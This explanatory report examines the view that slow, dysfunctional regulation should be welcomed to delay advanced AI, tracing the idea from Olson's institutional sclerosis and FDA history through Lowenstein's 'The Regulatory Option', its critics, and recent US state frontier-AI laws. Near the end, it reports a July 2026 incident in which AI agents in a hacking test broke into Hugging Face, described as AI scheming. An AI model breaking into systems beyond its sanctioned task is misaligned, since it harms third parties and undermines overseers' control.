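# Welcoming Slow and Clumsy Regulation as a Way to Delay AI

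## What regulatory sclerosis means and how it could delay AI

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity say they would welcome bad regulation of it. They think slow agencies, vague rules and many permit requirements would hold AI back for some years, and they value that delay more than good rules. This report calls this view the obstruction position.

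People who hold this view see a race between research that makes AI systems more capable and research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual work. If such a system arrives before anyone knows how to align it, people may get no second attempt, because a system more capable than they are could resist correction. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment*, argues that alignment is probably solvable but that solving it takes capable people and years of work, so "the actual enemy is time". This assumes that safety researchers keep making progress while the AI companies wait. A rule that slowed both equally would delay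 the outcome without changing it. The argument therefore supports a differential slowdown, which holds back dangerous capabilities more than safety research.

### Where the idea of sclerosis comes from

Regulatory sclerosis is the state in which rules, reviews and veto points have piled up until a field moves slowly or not at all, whatever their purpose. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote of "institutional sclerosis" in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Olson argued that some rich, peaceful countries grow slowly because stable societies accumulate "distributional coalitions", groups such as cartels, trade unions and professional associations that work to enlarge their own share of income and have little reason to care about the total. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) reprints four of the nine implications Olson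 drew from this, and two of those bear on AI. Coalitions "slow down a society's capacity to adopt new technologies", and as they multiply, regulation becomes more complex.

McLaughlin and Wong (2024) set out the arithmetic behind the theory in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*. A lobby whose members earn a share *s* of all income can win a transfer *R* through a rule that shrinks total income by *C*. The lobby collects all of *R* but bears only *sC* of the loss, so it gains whenever *R* > *sC*. Suppose its members earn 1 per cent of national income, and the rule brings them $10 million while costing the country $500 million. Their share of the loss is $5 million, so they come out $5 million ahead. Each such rule needs officials to enforce it, keeps lawyers busy looking for loopholes, and creates specialists who make their living from its complexity and lobby against simplifying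 it.

Most tests of Olson's theory support it, but they are not conclusive. McLaughlin and Wong cite the economist Jac Heckelman's tally of 28 statistical studies, all of which showed only correlation. Of these, 57 per cent supported institutional sclerosis, 18 per cent gave mixed results and 25 per cent gave no support. McLaughlin and Wong try to estimate a causal effect using the age of each US state, reasoning that older states have had longer to develop lobbies. They find that a 10 per cent increase in regulatory restrictions lowers a state's growth by 0.37 percentage points. This estimate should be treated with caution because it rests on 77 observations from 48 states, and older states differ from younger ones in many ways besides their lobbies. It also concerns whole economies, and one industry can grow quickly while the country's economy grows slowly.

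The related term "Eurosclerosis" became the label for Europe's high unemployment and slow job creation, which many economists blamed on rigid rules and generous benefits. The Herbert Giersch Stiftung lists it as the title of an October 1985 paper by the German economist Herbert Giersch. *Eurosclerosis at 40* (Schoefer, 2025) revives the diagnosis and suggests that rigid labour markets may contribute to Europe's weak record in technology.

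American lawyers use "ossification" for the claim that federal agencies can no longer issue rules within a reasonable time. McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) described a procedure burdened with extra steps, analyses and outside reviews. Later, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, he blamed presidents, Congress and the courts. The evidence for this claim is weaker than its popularity among legal scholars suggests. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined rulemaking at the US Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, found the evidence "mixed at best", and concluded that agencies still issued large numbers of rules fairly quickly.

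Ossification can work against the obstruction position. Where the law permits anything that no rule forbids, an agency that cannot finish its rules leaves companies free to proceed. Slow government delays AI only where a company needs approval before it may act.

### Why agencies drift towards delay

Olson's coalitions help explain why rules multiply, but they explain less well why honest officials who face no lobbying become slower over the years. In Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technological progress, attributes this slowdown to blame.

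If an official approves a new drug and it kills patients, newspapers name the victims and Congress asks who signed the approval. If she holds the drug back and patients die without it, hardly anyone connects those deaths with her decision. Nor does anyone thank her when an approved drug works. So she asks for one more study. Crawford relays an account from a former reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that must approve medicines before firms can sell them. In the early 1980s, the reviewer's team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

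Accidents then add to the pile. When harm gets through in spite of a review, people conclude that the review was too lax and put another layer on top. Hardly anyone takes the layer off again later, because removing a safeguard looks like not caring about safety. Crawford calls this the ratchet, and the FDA's own history follows the pattern closely:

- In 1906 Congress gave the agency's forerunner the power to act against false labelling, after the product was already on sale.
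- In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made the agency review every new drug for safety before sale. If the agency did not reply within 60 days, approval was automatic.
- Thalidomide, a tranquilliser sold in Europe as safe in pregnancy, then harmed some 10,000 infants. The FDA had kept it off the American market. In 1962 Congress nevertheless added a requirement to prove that drugs work, lengthened the review to 180 days and ended automatic approval.

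Ending automatic approval caused the most delay. Until 1962 a drug went through if the agency did nothing, but after that the agency could block a drug by not acting, whether because it lacked staff or was afraid to decide. Thalidomide also shows why voters accepted the added layers of regulation, since American caution had just spared many children.

Courts can ratchet up regulation, as legislatures can. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major actions. Opponents of a project sue, claiming that the description is not detailed enough, and whenever a court agrees, every later description has to meet the higher standard. Early statements were normally under ten typewritten pages, but those from 2013 to 2017 averaged 586 pages, excluding appendices. This can happen without anyone acting foolishly. Marginal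 Revolution quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who looked into many such failures of American government and kept meeting well-meaning people who gave rational accounts of their decisions. Most of them feared being blamed for some unlikely harm.

Regulatory sclerosis is a tendency with exceptions. Crawford is a critic of review and approval, and he picked cases in which it went wrong. He grants that building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences seem to have made people safer without stifling anything, and he says he would like to understand why. The speed of the change also varies. By the account he relies on, the boards that vet the ethics of American medical research worked well for almost 25 years after 1974. They became sclerotic only after a patient's death in 1998, when a federal office shut down every study at Johns Hopkins University and many at a dozen or so other centres.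 The rules for nuclear power, by contrast, tightened rapidly within a few years around 1970. Anyone who counts on a new AI agency to become sclerotic is therefore guessing both whether it will and how fast. If AGI is only a few years off, a change that takes 25 years would come too late to delay it, which gives the boldest supporters of obstruction a reason to want the defects written in from the start.

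### How rules could slow AI

Regulation could hold AI back through several channels, and they reach different parts of the business.

- Approval before release: a developer waits for an agency's clearance before selling a model, as drug companies wait for the FDA. *The Regulatory Option*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes exactly this.
- Compliance work: Google DeepMind's staff fill out forms on how their latest project will affect jobs, to take an example from the same post.
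- Liability suits: courts hold OpenAI responsible for discrimination by its systems, and its managers lose a day a week to committee meetings about it.
- Construction permits: a data centre, or a factory that makes its chips, stays unbuilt while an agency finishes an environmental statement.
- Limits on chips: a government restricts the production or export of the specialised chips on which companies train AI models, and developers without them train smaller models or wait.

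Rules on approval, compliance and liability apply mainly to products, so a company barred from selling a model can often still use it in-house and train the next one. Permit requirements and chip limits restrict compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. They constrain frontier AI most, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors, because it needs the most compute.

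Liability may not delay AI much. Crawford points to the early twentieth century, when a change in the law made it harder for factory owners to avoid paying for injuries. The owners invested in safety engineering, and injury rates fell by around 90 per cent while the factories kept running.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing AI" to mean reducing the speed of AI progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, or halting a category of work until people can be confident that it is safe. Obstruction mostly slows AI progress in general, and does so bluntly. People who want to steer effort away from the riskiest work tend to favour targeted regulation, meaning rules that address a named danger of the most capable systems and leave other work alone. People who want a halt ask for a moratorium, a legal stop to an activity for a set time or until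 stated conditions are met.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the quarrel over the obstruction position comes from treating three claims as one:

1. Dysfunctional rules would slow AI.
2. Slowing AI is good.
3. People should therefore support such rules, knowing that they are bad.

Crawford believes something close to the claim that dysfunctional rules slow technology, but instead of welcoming such rules, he concludes that governments should find other ways to manage risk. Grace leans towards thinking that slowing AI is good. She holds no strong view on whether anyone should do it, but her first guess is a strong "probably". Her list of methods includes precautions that laboratories agree among themselves, limits on chips, and persuading researchers and funders to move to other projects. None of these methods depends on a rule being bad.

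Someone can believe that bad rules slow AI and that slowing AI is good without supporting bad rules. The case for supporting them depends on four more conditions. The delay must fall on dangerous work, and not chiefly on, say, hospitals that want software to read scans. There must be no better rule that is politically achievable, since otherwise the effort should go toward that rule instead. The harm the rule does in the meantime must be smaller than the danger it defers. And it must be acceptable to ask a legislature for a law because of its faults. A critic can reject any one of these conditions while accepting the others, which is why opponents of the position often disagree with one another.

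### How far its holders go

The strongest version of the position recommends designing rules to be dysfunctional. *The Regulatory Option* calls for "the stupidest possible regulation so long as it gums up the works", with vague wording, favours to special interests, and arbitrary powers for officials and courts. Politicians worried about jobs or discrimination would get clauses on those subjects, although the post treats both worries as trivial beside extinction. The clauses would serve as a pretext, meaning a stated reason for a rule that differs from its supporters' real one.

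A more moderate supporter of this view would prefer a good rule but accept a clumsy one if the alternative were no rule at all. One reader, replying to *The Regulatory Option*, applies this reasoning even to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The reader concedes that such a regulator might approve something it should have stopped, but asks, "surely some stamping process is better than none?"

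The mildest supporters of this view tolerate obstruction by people who have their own reasons for it, without writing any rules themselves. Olson's theory predicts that there will be many such people. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* gives the example of tax consultants, who earn their living from complex tax codes that AI could handle at a fraction of the cost, and so have a motive to resist it. Someone who fears extinction may think this a poor motive and still choose not to argue with the consultants. The gain is doubtful, however, because tax consultants can keep AI out of tax offices but do little to stop a company from training a stronger model, beyond reducing the sales that help pay for it.

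How far people take this view also determines what would change their minds. Those who accept a clumsy rule only because they can't get a better one should drop it as soon as a better one can pass. Those who want the clumsiness itself would not be persuaded by a well-made rule, because it would let harmless AI work proceed quickly and they want to slow all AI work. A critic would have to show them that the delay would not happen or would do harm. Those who only tolerate other people's obstruction have committed themselves to nothing, and can start objecting as soon as it holds up safety research.

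## The case for welcoming obstructive regulation

Matthew Lowenstein made the fullest argument for writing dysfunctional rules on purpose in *The Regulatory Option*, posted on LessWrong in 2022. Lowenstein, who was not an AI researcher, called himself a "wordcel", slang for someone better with words than with numbers. He said he had discovered the alignment problem too late to learn the mathematics, and offered to become a lobbyist instead. His post replied to "Death with Dignity", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment. Yudkowsky had written that humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI, but that people should keep working to improve its small chances. Lowenstein accepted the forecast but thought Yudkowsky's readers had neglected regulation as a way to improve those chances.

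### The argument step by step

1. Nobody knows how to align an AGI and one may arrive soon, so humanity's chance of survival is close to zero.
2. That chance depends on how much time is left as well as on the state of the science. Delaying AGI raises it even if no researcher has a promising idea today.
3. Regulation has a terrible record of making consumers, investors and workers better off, but it reliably stalls the industries it covers.
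4. People normally count the stalling as a defect. If an industry is on course to kill everyone, they should count it as a benefit, along with the vague wording and arbitrary official powers that cause it.
5. People who fear AI should therefore lobby for an agency that puts obstacles like the FDA's in front of AI research, and should spend no effort on making it a good agency.

The post takes its title from the second step. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. When the share trades far above that price, nobody would use the option today, but traders still pay something for it because the share might fall before the date. They pay more when more time is left. Lowenstein thinks humanity's prospects are similar. They look worthless judged by what alignment researchers can do now, but each added year gives someone another chance to find a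 solution.

The comparison also helps explain why bad law worries him so little. Someone who buys an option can lose only its price, and someone who thinks survival is already almost impossible has little to lose by backing a clumsy agency. The case depends heavily on that belief. Let *q* be the chance of survival without the agency, *h* the chance that the agency stops AGI, and *c* the chance that it wrecks an alignment effort that would have succeeded. The agency then changes the chance of survival by *h*(1 − *q*) − *cq*. If *q* is 1 per cent and *h* is 5 per cent, the first term adds 4.95 percentage points. Even if the agency were certain to wreck any effort that would have succeeded, the second term would subtract only 1 point. If *q* is high, the second term matters far more, and the same agency can easily do net harm.

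Lowenstein guesses, without giving a calculation, that in at least 5 per cent of the possible worlds with intrusive AI agencies, a sufficiently arbitrary and bloated bureaucracy would halt AGI indefinitely. This estimate applies only to worlds where the agency already exists. If lobbyists had a one-in-ten chance of getting such an agency, their efforts would raise the chance of halting AGI by about half a percentage point rather than 5. Lowenstein would still think that worth trying for, since he thinks the alternative is almost certain death.

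For the third step he relies mostly on the FDA. He cites Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written at length about the agency's effect on drug development, and supposes that other regulators have similar effects. He also doubts that social scientists can measure regulation well, so his claim that regulation reliably stalls growth rests on a few notorious cases, which someone looking for stalled industries would naturally find.

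### Why careless drafting would not matter

Lowenstein calls regulation "robust to entropy". He uses "entropy" to mean the accidents that make a law's effects differ from its purpose, such as loose wording, poor hiring, or a judge who awards excessive damages. Lawmakers who want a productive drug industry have to guard against these accidents, because a drafting mistake might make it illegal to sell insulin. People who write building codes have to as well, because a code that is slightly too strict can price poor people out of housing. He thinks most such accidents reduce activity, so someone who wants less activity can let them happen and needs neither expert drafters nor wise officials.

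Lowenstein used this to answer an objection that Yudkowsky had endorsed. Another LessWrong member had argued that compliance departments could not tell dangerous AI from harmless AI, and Lowenstein took this to mean that they would let the dangerous kind through. He replied that officials who cannot tell the two apart will block both, because they err on the side of caution. Crawford's account of the FDA supports him, since it describes officials who are held responsible for the products they approve but hardly ever for those they hold back. But the reply works only where companies must ask permission first.

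A second difficulty is that many faults in a law are deliberate. A company with good lawyers will ask for a narrow definition, an exemption for existing models, or a deadline after which approval becomes automatic, and each of these speeds the company up. Lowenstein argues as if the faults in a law were random. If Olson is right that organised groups shape rules to suit themselves, many of them won't be.

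Some of his readers raised regulatory capture for this reason. One supporter answered that capture might help, because a regulator that favours a few large companies drives out the rest, and a few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many. The industry's recent history counts against this argument, because having only a few rivals did not produce restraint. Ezra Klein (2023), in *The surprising thing AI engineers will tell you if you let them*, wrote that competition forced Microsoft, Google, Meta and a few other firms to go too fast, because any company that slowed to a safe pace risked irrelevance.

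### A bill with something for everyone

Lowenstein argues that obstructive regulation should also be easier to pass than good regulation. Legislators usually want to preserve most of what an industry produces. A bill on fracking, for example, has to protect the water supply and still let companies extract gas, so environmental and petroleum lobbyists must each give something up. Someone who wants the industry to stall has no output to protect and can accept every group's demands. Democrats who worry that AI will discriminate against minorities get a clause, and so do Republicans who worry that it will promote non-binary gender identities. Ideally, he writes, the law would forbid both discriminating against such identities and promoting them. He jokes that AI companies' compliance departments should answer for everything down to AGI's effect on the flavour of chocolate, and a company could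 never finish complying with a duty that has no limits.

He replied to those who thought such a law politically impossible that they overestimated AI researchers' opposition and their influence on legislation. American regulation, he remarked, hardly seems to require the consent of industry experts. He also did not mind making enemies of researchers, since he wanted to slow all AI research and had no friendly part of it to protect. One forum member, commenting on a similar plan to ban AGI through policy, suggested that campaigners first test such confidence on an easier case by trying to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

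The coalition argument is the most politically realistic part of the case, because each group brings its own votes and lobbyists. But clauses on jobs, discrimination and gender identity mainly affect products and don't restrict in-house training, so the bill that offends the fewest legislators may also do the least to slow frontier AI. And if drafters offer every group what it wants, the AI companies will make requests too.

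*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, posted under the pseudonym Norman Borlaug, describes what a campaign of this kind would involve. Lobbyists would ask Congress for a committee on "AI bias and public welfare", and every advanced model would need its approval before release. Universities would have to put AI papers through ethics review, with a new requirement each time something embarrassed them. Think tanks would write papers on harms that particular members of Congress already cared about. The post also describes an imagined television interview with the family of a man who lost his job to AI and died of a drug overdose. Effective altruists with high-level contacts in the Chinese Communist Party would pursue the same thing in China.

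This plan deliberately copies a process that normally produces regulatory sclerosis by accident. The writer's examples include American zoning, which a few thousand residents made restrictive by turning up at council meetings, and military contracts that guarantee suppliers a profit on top of their costs. But those residents and suppliers wanted the rules themselves and kept defending them for decades. A campaign based on other people's complaints would need those people to stay interested after they got the clause they wanted.

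### Lowenstein's replies to his critics

Critics first objected to the comparison with the FDA, asking why anyone would want another such agency if the FDA kills patients by keeping good medicines from them. Lowenstein answered that regulators harm the public mostly by impeding production, and that whether this does harm depends on the product. If Pfizer were almost certain to develop a pill that would instantly wipe out humanity, everyone would be glad of the FDA's delays. He thinks AI companies are in that position.

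The reply is valid if one grants the premise about the pill. Lowenstein accepted that without an AI agency some start-up might cure Alzheimer's disease, or even ageing, at least a decade before AGI arrived, and that the agency might therefore condemn patients to dementia. He weighed their lives against human extinction and strongly favoured delay. The comparison leaves out the many useful products that AI companies make besides the one he fears. A rule that stopped only the lethal pill would be better than one that stopped every medicine. He prefers the broader rule only because he has given up on getting the narrower one, writing that the ship of intelligent regulation "has sailed".

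Another critic feared what governments would do with a superintelligence if a regulator gave them one, and listed the crimes of Nazi, communist and present-day dictatorships. Lowenstein replied that permanent regulatory agencies don't commit such atrocities and aren't capable of them, and that the harm they do comes from keeping useful goods from people. A reader who agreed added that an agency with the power to slow a company down lacks the legal authority or skill to seize its AI and run it. This is a fair description of the FDA, but it is less reassuring about a government that sees AI as a source of military power, since such a government need not act through its regulator.

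Lowenstein then went further. He said that an AI under anyone's control, even Hitler's, would be better than one that nobody controlled, and that having to worry about that would be "a WONDERFUL problem to have". People who consider permanent tyranny nearly as bad as extinction will disagree. The remark shows how much his case depends on treating uncontrolled AI as worse than every other outcome.

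Lowenstein argued that even if American rules only meant that China built the fatal system a few years later, the extra years would be well worth the effort. He also expected China to copy the rules, because he thinks governments share what the investor Warren Buffett calls the "institutional imperative", companies' habit of mindlessly imitating their peers. He said that China already models much of its regulation on America's and Japan's, and predicted that it would follow an American AI commission "with due haste". A supporter suggested that slowing American research might also slow research abroad, because scientists there build on what American scientists publish.

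The evidence on whether governments copy each other's regulation is mixed. One reader pointed out that the European Union's data protection law had not led the United States or China to do anything similar, and another replied that California had passed a milder version. Klein noted in April 2023 that China had just proposed AI rules much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe was considering, which made him doubt that America was in a race with China. If he was right, China did not need an American agency to imitate, which weakens Lowenstein's argument about copying but supports his conclusion. But those were draft rules, and a government can restrict what chatbots tell the public while its companies keep training stronger models.

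He conceded one point, that an AI agency might stop MIRI's safety research while barely slowing DeepMind, which had plenty of money for compliance. He said he took this risk "very, very seriously", and he had already promised in his post to drop the plan if someone showed him it was a bad idea.

### A joke by Yudkowsky and an essay by Alexander

Two better-known writers are sometimes cited as sources of the obstruction position, but neither recommended it in the passages people have in mind. Lowenstein reports that Yudkowsky once joked that government funding of AI research might be a good thing because progress would stall, and Lowenstein then proposed taking the idea seriously. The joke is second-hand and concerns public funding. Grant procedures can stifle only the research a government pays for, and private companies do most of the work on frontier AI. To reach those companies, Lowenstein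 had to apply the idea to regulation instead, where the joke no longer obviously applies. On regulation, Yudkowsky had endorsed the sceptical comment about compliance departments.

In his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He thought that people who build AI and people who fear it lived in much this way, although many of those who fear it believed that the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI. He wrote that someone who took this belief seriously might be cooler towards friends who took jobs advancing AI, or might agitate for regulation, either because they trusted the government to regulate wisely or because they expected "burdensome rules that hamstring the industry". His examples of rules that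 had effectively stopped an industry were the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power.

Alexander introduced all this with the words "the argument goes", so he was reporting the case rather than making it. Grace read the essay as giving reasons against slowing AI, such as the danger of losing an arms race. When an interviewer later titled part of a conversation with her "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress", Alexander said he was not sure she really disagreed with him. He has also said there is a more than 50 per cent chance that, without AI, humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century, a belief that gives him a strong reason to fear rules that stop AI for good.

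The passage still matters to the history of the position because it presented deliberate obstruction as one of two ordinary motives for supporting regulation, without the provocation in Lowenstein's post. It also shows that two people can lobby for the same bill even if one hopes for competent officials and the other for incompetent ones.

### Who holds the view now

One of the two writers who planned a campaign of obstruction has given it up. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* proposed the committee on AI bias, but a year later its writer said the post had come out of strong emotion and not enough thought. The revised plan would require new systems to pass safety benchmarks and to be reasonably interpretable, meaning people could work out why a system does what it does. Eventually it would add a hard cap on the compute companies may use to train a model. The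 cap would fall over time because better methods let developers get more from the same chips.

The revised plan partly resembles a milder view that appeared in the mainstream press. Klein ended his 2023 column in the *New York Times* by telling regulators not to fear "imperfect rules that slow a young industry", because people inside the companies had told him they wanted someone to slow them down. He did not want the rules to be imperfect, though. He prioritised interpretability, security against theft, audits, legal liability, and limits on how human an AI system may seem, and he criticised the European Union's proposed AI law for regulating the uses of AI while barely covering the underlying models.

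He described a subtler route to delay in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. He thought that telling companies "we're going to slow you down" was a weak political position, but that requiring them to achieve something before they could release a product was a strong one. He thought campaigners could win a fight for a level of interpretability that would make the major systems of the day unlawful, because their makers did not know how to provide it. Such a rule would stall the industry as thoroughly as anything Lowenstein wanted, but its supporters could state its purpose openly, and the delay would end once a company met the standard. A clumsy rule gives companies no such way to end the delay, which is an advantage only to someone who does not trust any standard to be strict enough.

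In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the incident had changed their mind about heavier regulation, because nobody knew how to spot or prevent such scheming by AI systems. They had earlier balked at what they recalled as Alexander's proposal to regulate AI like clinical drugs, because of the "sclerosis" of the FDA and similar bodies. Now they thought governments should treat frontier AI like nuclear technology, where "onerous regulation is likely good", and they wanted companies to stop training new models indefinitely.

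This convert still considers most bureaucratic regulation bad but believes that the heavy rules on nuclear technology and air safety have made people better off. Lowenstein, by contrast, thinks nuclear regulation did harm and wants the same harm done to AI. The convert also believes that existing AI is good enough to speed up work on cancer, so a halt would sacrifice less than it once seemed to. Neither now regards the slowness of an FDA-style agency as a sufficient reason to reject one for AI.

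Anonymous and little-known contributors to online discussions make looser versions of this argument. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) criticized the case for regulating AI, and one person replied that supporters of regulation already knew how often it goes wrong but thought the unregulated alternative was worse. Another asked why anyone who had accepted "Death with Dignity" would reject regulation for being imperfect, since by their own account there was nothing left to preserve. Others answer that people who think everything is lost should take more care, because their best hope is that they are mistaken.

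One contributor defended flawed rules without relying on despair, arguing that they would get governments used to treating AI as an unsafe industry in need of oversight, so that governments would respond more coherently after a serious accident. The contributor did not extend this defence to rules that make things outright worse. More casually, a reader of an economics blog admitted to knowing very little about regulation but still felt that "bad regulation would be preferable to no regulation" where extinction was at stake. The blog's host asked how somebody who knew so little could be confident of that.

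It is hard to say how many people hold the obstruction position, because no survey seems to have asked about it. The evidence is a few essays and comment threads on forums where people who fear AI gather, and the most active commenters may not be typical even of those forums. One reviewer of Grace's essay recalled a large shift among colleagues, around the time she published it, towards trying to slow AI. That is evidence that they wanted to slow AI, but not that they wanted bad rules. The organised campaigns for a pause ask for a halt, which their supporters can want without wanting incompetent officials.

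Public statements may understate support for obstructive regulation. One reader of the proposal for a committee on AI bias was wary of it because cleverer people usually dismissed such ideas. Another replied that those people might have other reasons for keeping quiet. The second reader had asked a safety researcher at a large AI company about people who call AI research bad. The researcher looked afraid and said the subject was hard to think about because it might cause conflict with colleagues. Someone well versed in AI safety had said privately that it would probably help if the public tried to slow AI, but that they personally had good, altruistic reasons not to join in. People who want regulation because it is slow and clumsy have another reason to keep quiet, since legislators are unlikely to pass a bill whose supporters admit hoping it works badly.

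## The case for slowing AI only through well-made rules or an outright ban

Many people who share Lowenstein's fear of AI reject his method. Some want targeted regulation that places little burden on AI companies. Others would accept an imperfect law now because they doubt a better one will come in time. Still others distrust regulators as much as Lowenstein does and conclude that governments should ban the dangerous work.

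### How cheap good rules might be

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues that the safety laws American legislators had passed or proposed would hardly slow the country's companies. He discusses California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. By his account, these would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may do, and not to punish whistleblowers. The companies would also have to test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and report any that could to the government.

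He reaches his estimate of the cost in a few steps:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on publicly available models. Alexander puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year.
2. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he allows $25 million for a company such as OpenAI to do the same work.
3. He expected GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model at the time, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. Testing would add a thousandth to that at most.
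4. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
5. He had heard that campaigners would next ask for outside audits and for chips that report their location. He guesses that these would add "maybe another 1%".

The total is 1–2 per cent of training costs. He calculates that if American companies could train a model ten times larger than China's best before the rules, they could train one about 9.8 times larger afterwards.

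These numbers are all rough. Alexander estimated the budgets himself, the training cost was a forecast, and the tenfold correction came from people he does not name. The percentage also assumes a very large training run; if a company spent $1 billion on one, the same $25 million would be 2.5 per cent before any correction.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought the calculation worked only if safety staff could do their jobs without affecting anyone else's, which he says happens in no organisation. Coordinating with them slows everyone down, and he thinks speed matters more than the wage bill. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he believes the strain it puts on the business far exceeds that share. He also suspected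 that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would dislike more compliance work. A reader disagreed, saying that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

Krishnan does not measure the strain Facebook's lawyers cause, and he grants that Facebook presumably thinks they are worth it. The employees Alexander consulted had already counted delay in their 1 per cent figure. So the two writers disagree about the size of a correction that neither has measured. They are closer on the rules themselves. Krishnan would support some disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, and pre-release tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. He worries more about the ratchet that Crawford described, and gives finance after 2008 and aviation after 2001 as examples.

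Krishnan's objection gives someone who holds the obstruction position a reason to support regulation. If safety staff and lawyers slow a company far more than they cost it, even modest laws would delay AI. If Alexander is right, such laws would delay it very little. He estimates that ten times more compute is worth a lead of one to two years. On that logarithmic scale, losing 2 per cent of its compute would set a company back by about 0.9 per cent of one to two years, or three to six days.

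One camp therefore tells legislators that safety rules are nearly free, while the other wants rules because they are expensive. Each makes the other's job harder. A company lobbyist who wants to discredit the 1 per cent figure can quote people who hope for far more burdensome rules. Alexander recognises that some opponents may want to stop the safety movement before its demands grow, and he concedes that future rules could be strong enough to slow American AI substantially. He also recommends small rules to avoid large ones. He thinks governments might overreact to even a minor AI accident, as they did with aviation after the September 2001 attacks, and that modest precautions make such an accident less likely. Without an accident, people who want onerous rules would lose their best opportunity to get them.

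Alexander does think regulation can do a lot of damage, but he expects that damage from a different kind of law. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected and hear appeals. He thinks such duties scare small organisations away from AI and barely affect the trillion-dollar companies that train the models. Lowenstein's bill would contain many such clauses.

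### What the states have passed

The laws that American states have adopted resemble Alexander's list. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and then convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The experts recommended more transparency, and the legislature built SB 53 around that recommendation. New York and Illinois followed with laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template.

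| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version became law | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Main disclosure | Safety framework, updated yearly, and reports on new models | Safety plan and reports on new models | Safety framework, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
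| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations and apply their fullest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses very similar thresholds. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. None of the three states requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model, so a developer that files the required documents can continue without delay.

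Illinois goes furthest. Its law covers models that a company uses only in-house, which product rules would miss, by requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in that use. The law's audit requirement is also new. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it.

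Alexander predicted that campaigners would ask for audits next, and Illinois required them about seven months later. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft bill to have the federal government license auditors for the largest developers, and that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. The demands are growing as Krishnan expected, which gives him some support. It will not be clear before 2028 whether audits add only another 1 per cent.

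### Taking the law on offer

In June 2025 no state had a law aimed at AI catastrophes. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not signed it, and several writers who agreed that AI could cause mass deaths were urging her not to. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought they were wrong to oppose it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he went through their objections, which were that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, that the state's attorney general lacked the staff to enforce the law well, that there might be too few auditors, and that the fines could be too small for large companies and too big for small ones.

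Salib accepted much of this but replied that it applied to nearly any law. Every law contains some vague terms, and they can even help when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. He thought rejecting the bill made sense only if its critics could describe a better one and had reason to think Congress would offer it, and he saw little sign of either. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and he considered the average AI bill "horrible", so he thought whatever Congress eventually produced would probably be worse. Meanwhile, AI would keep improving, and he called four years "an eternity" in that field.

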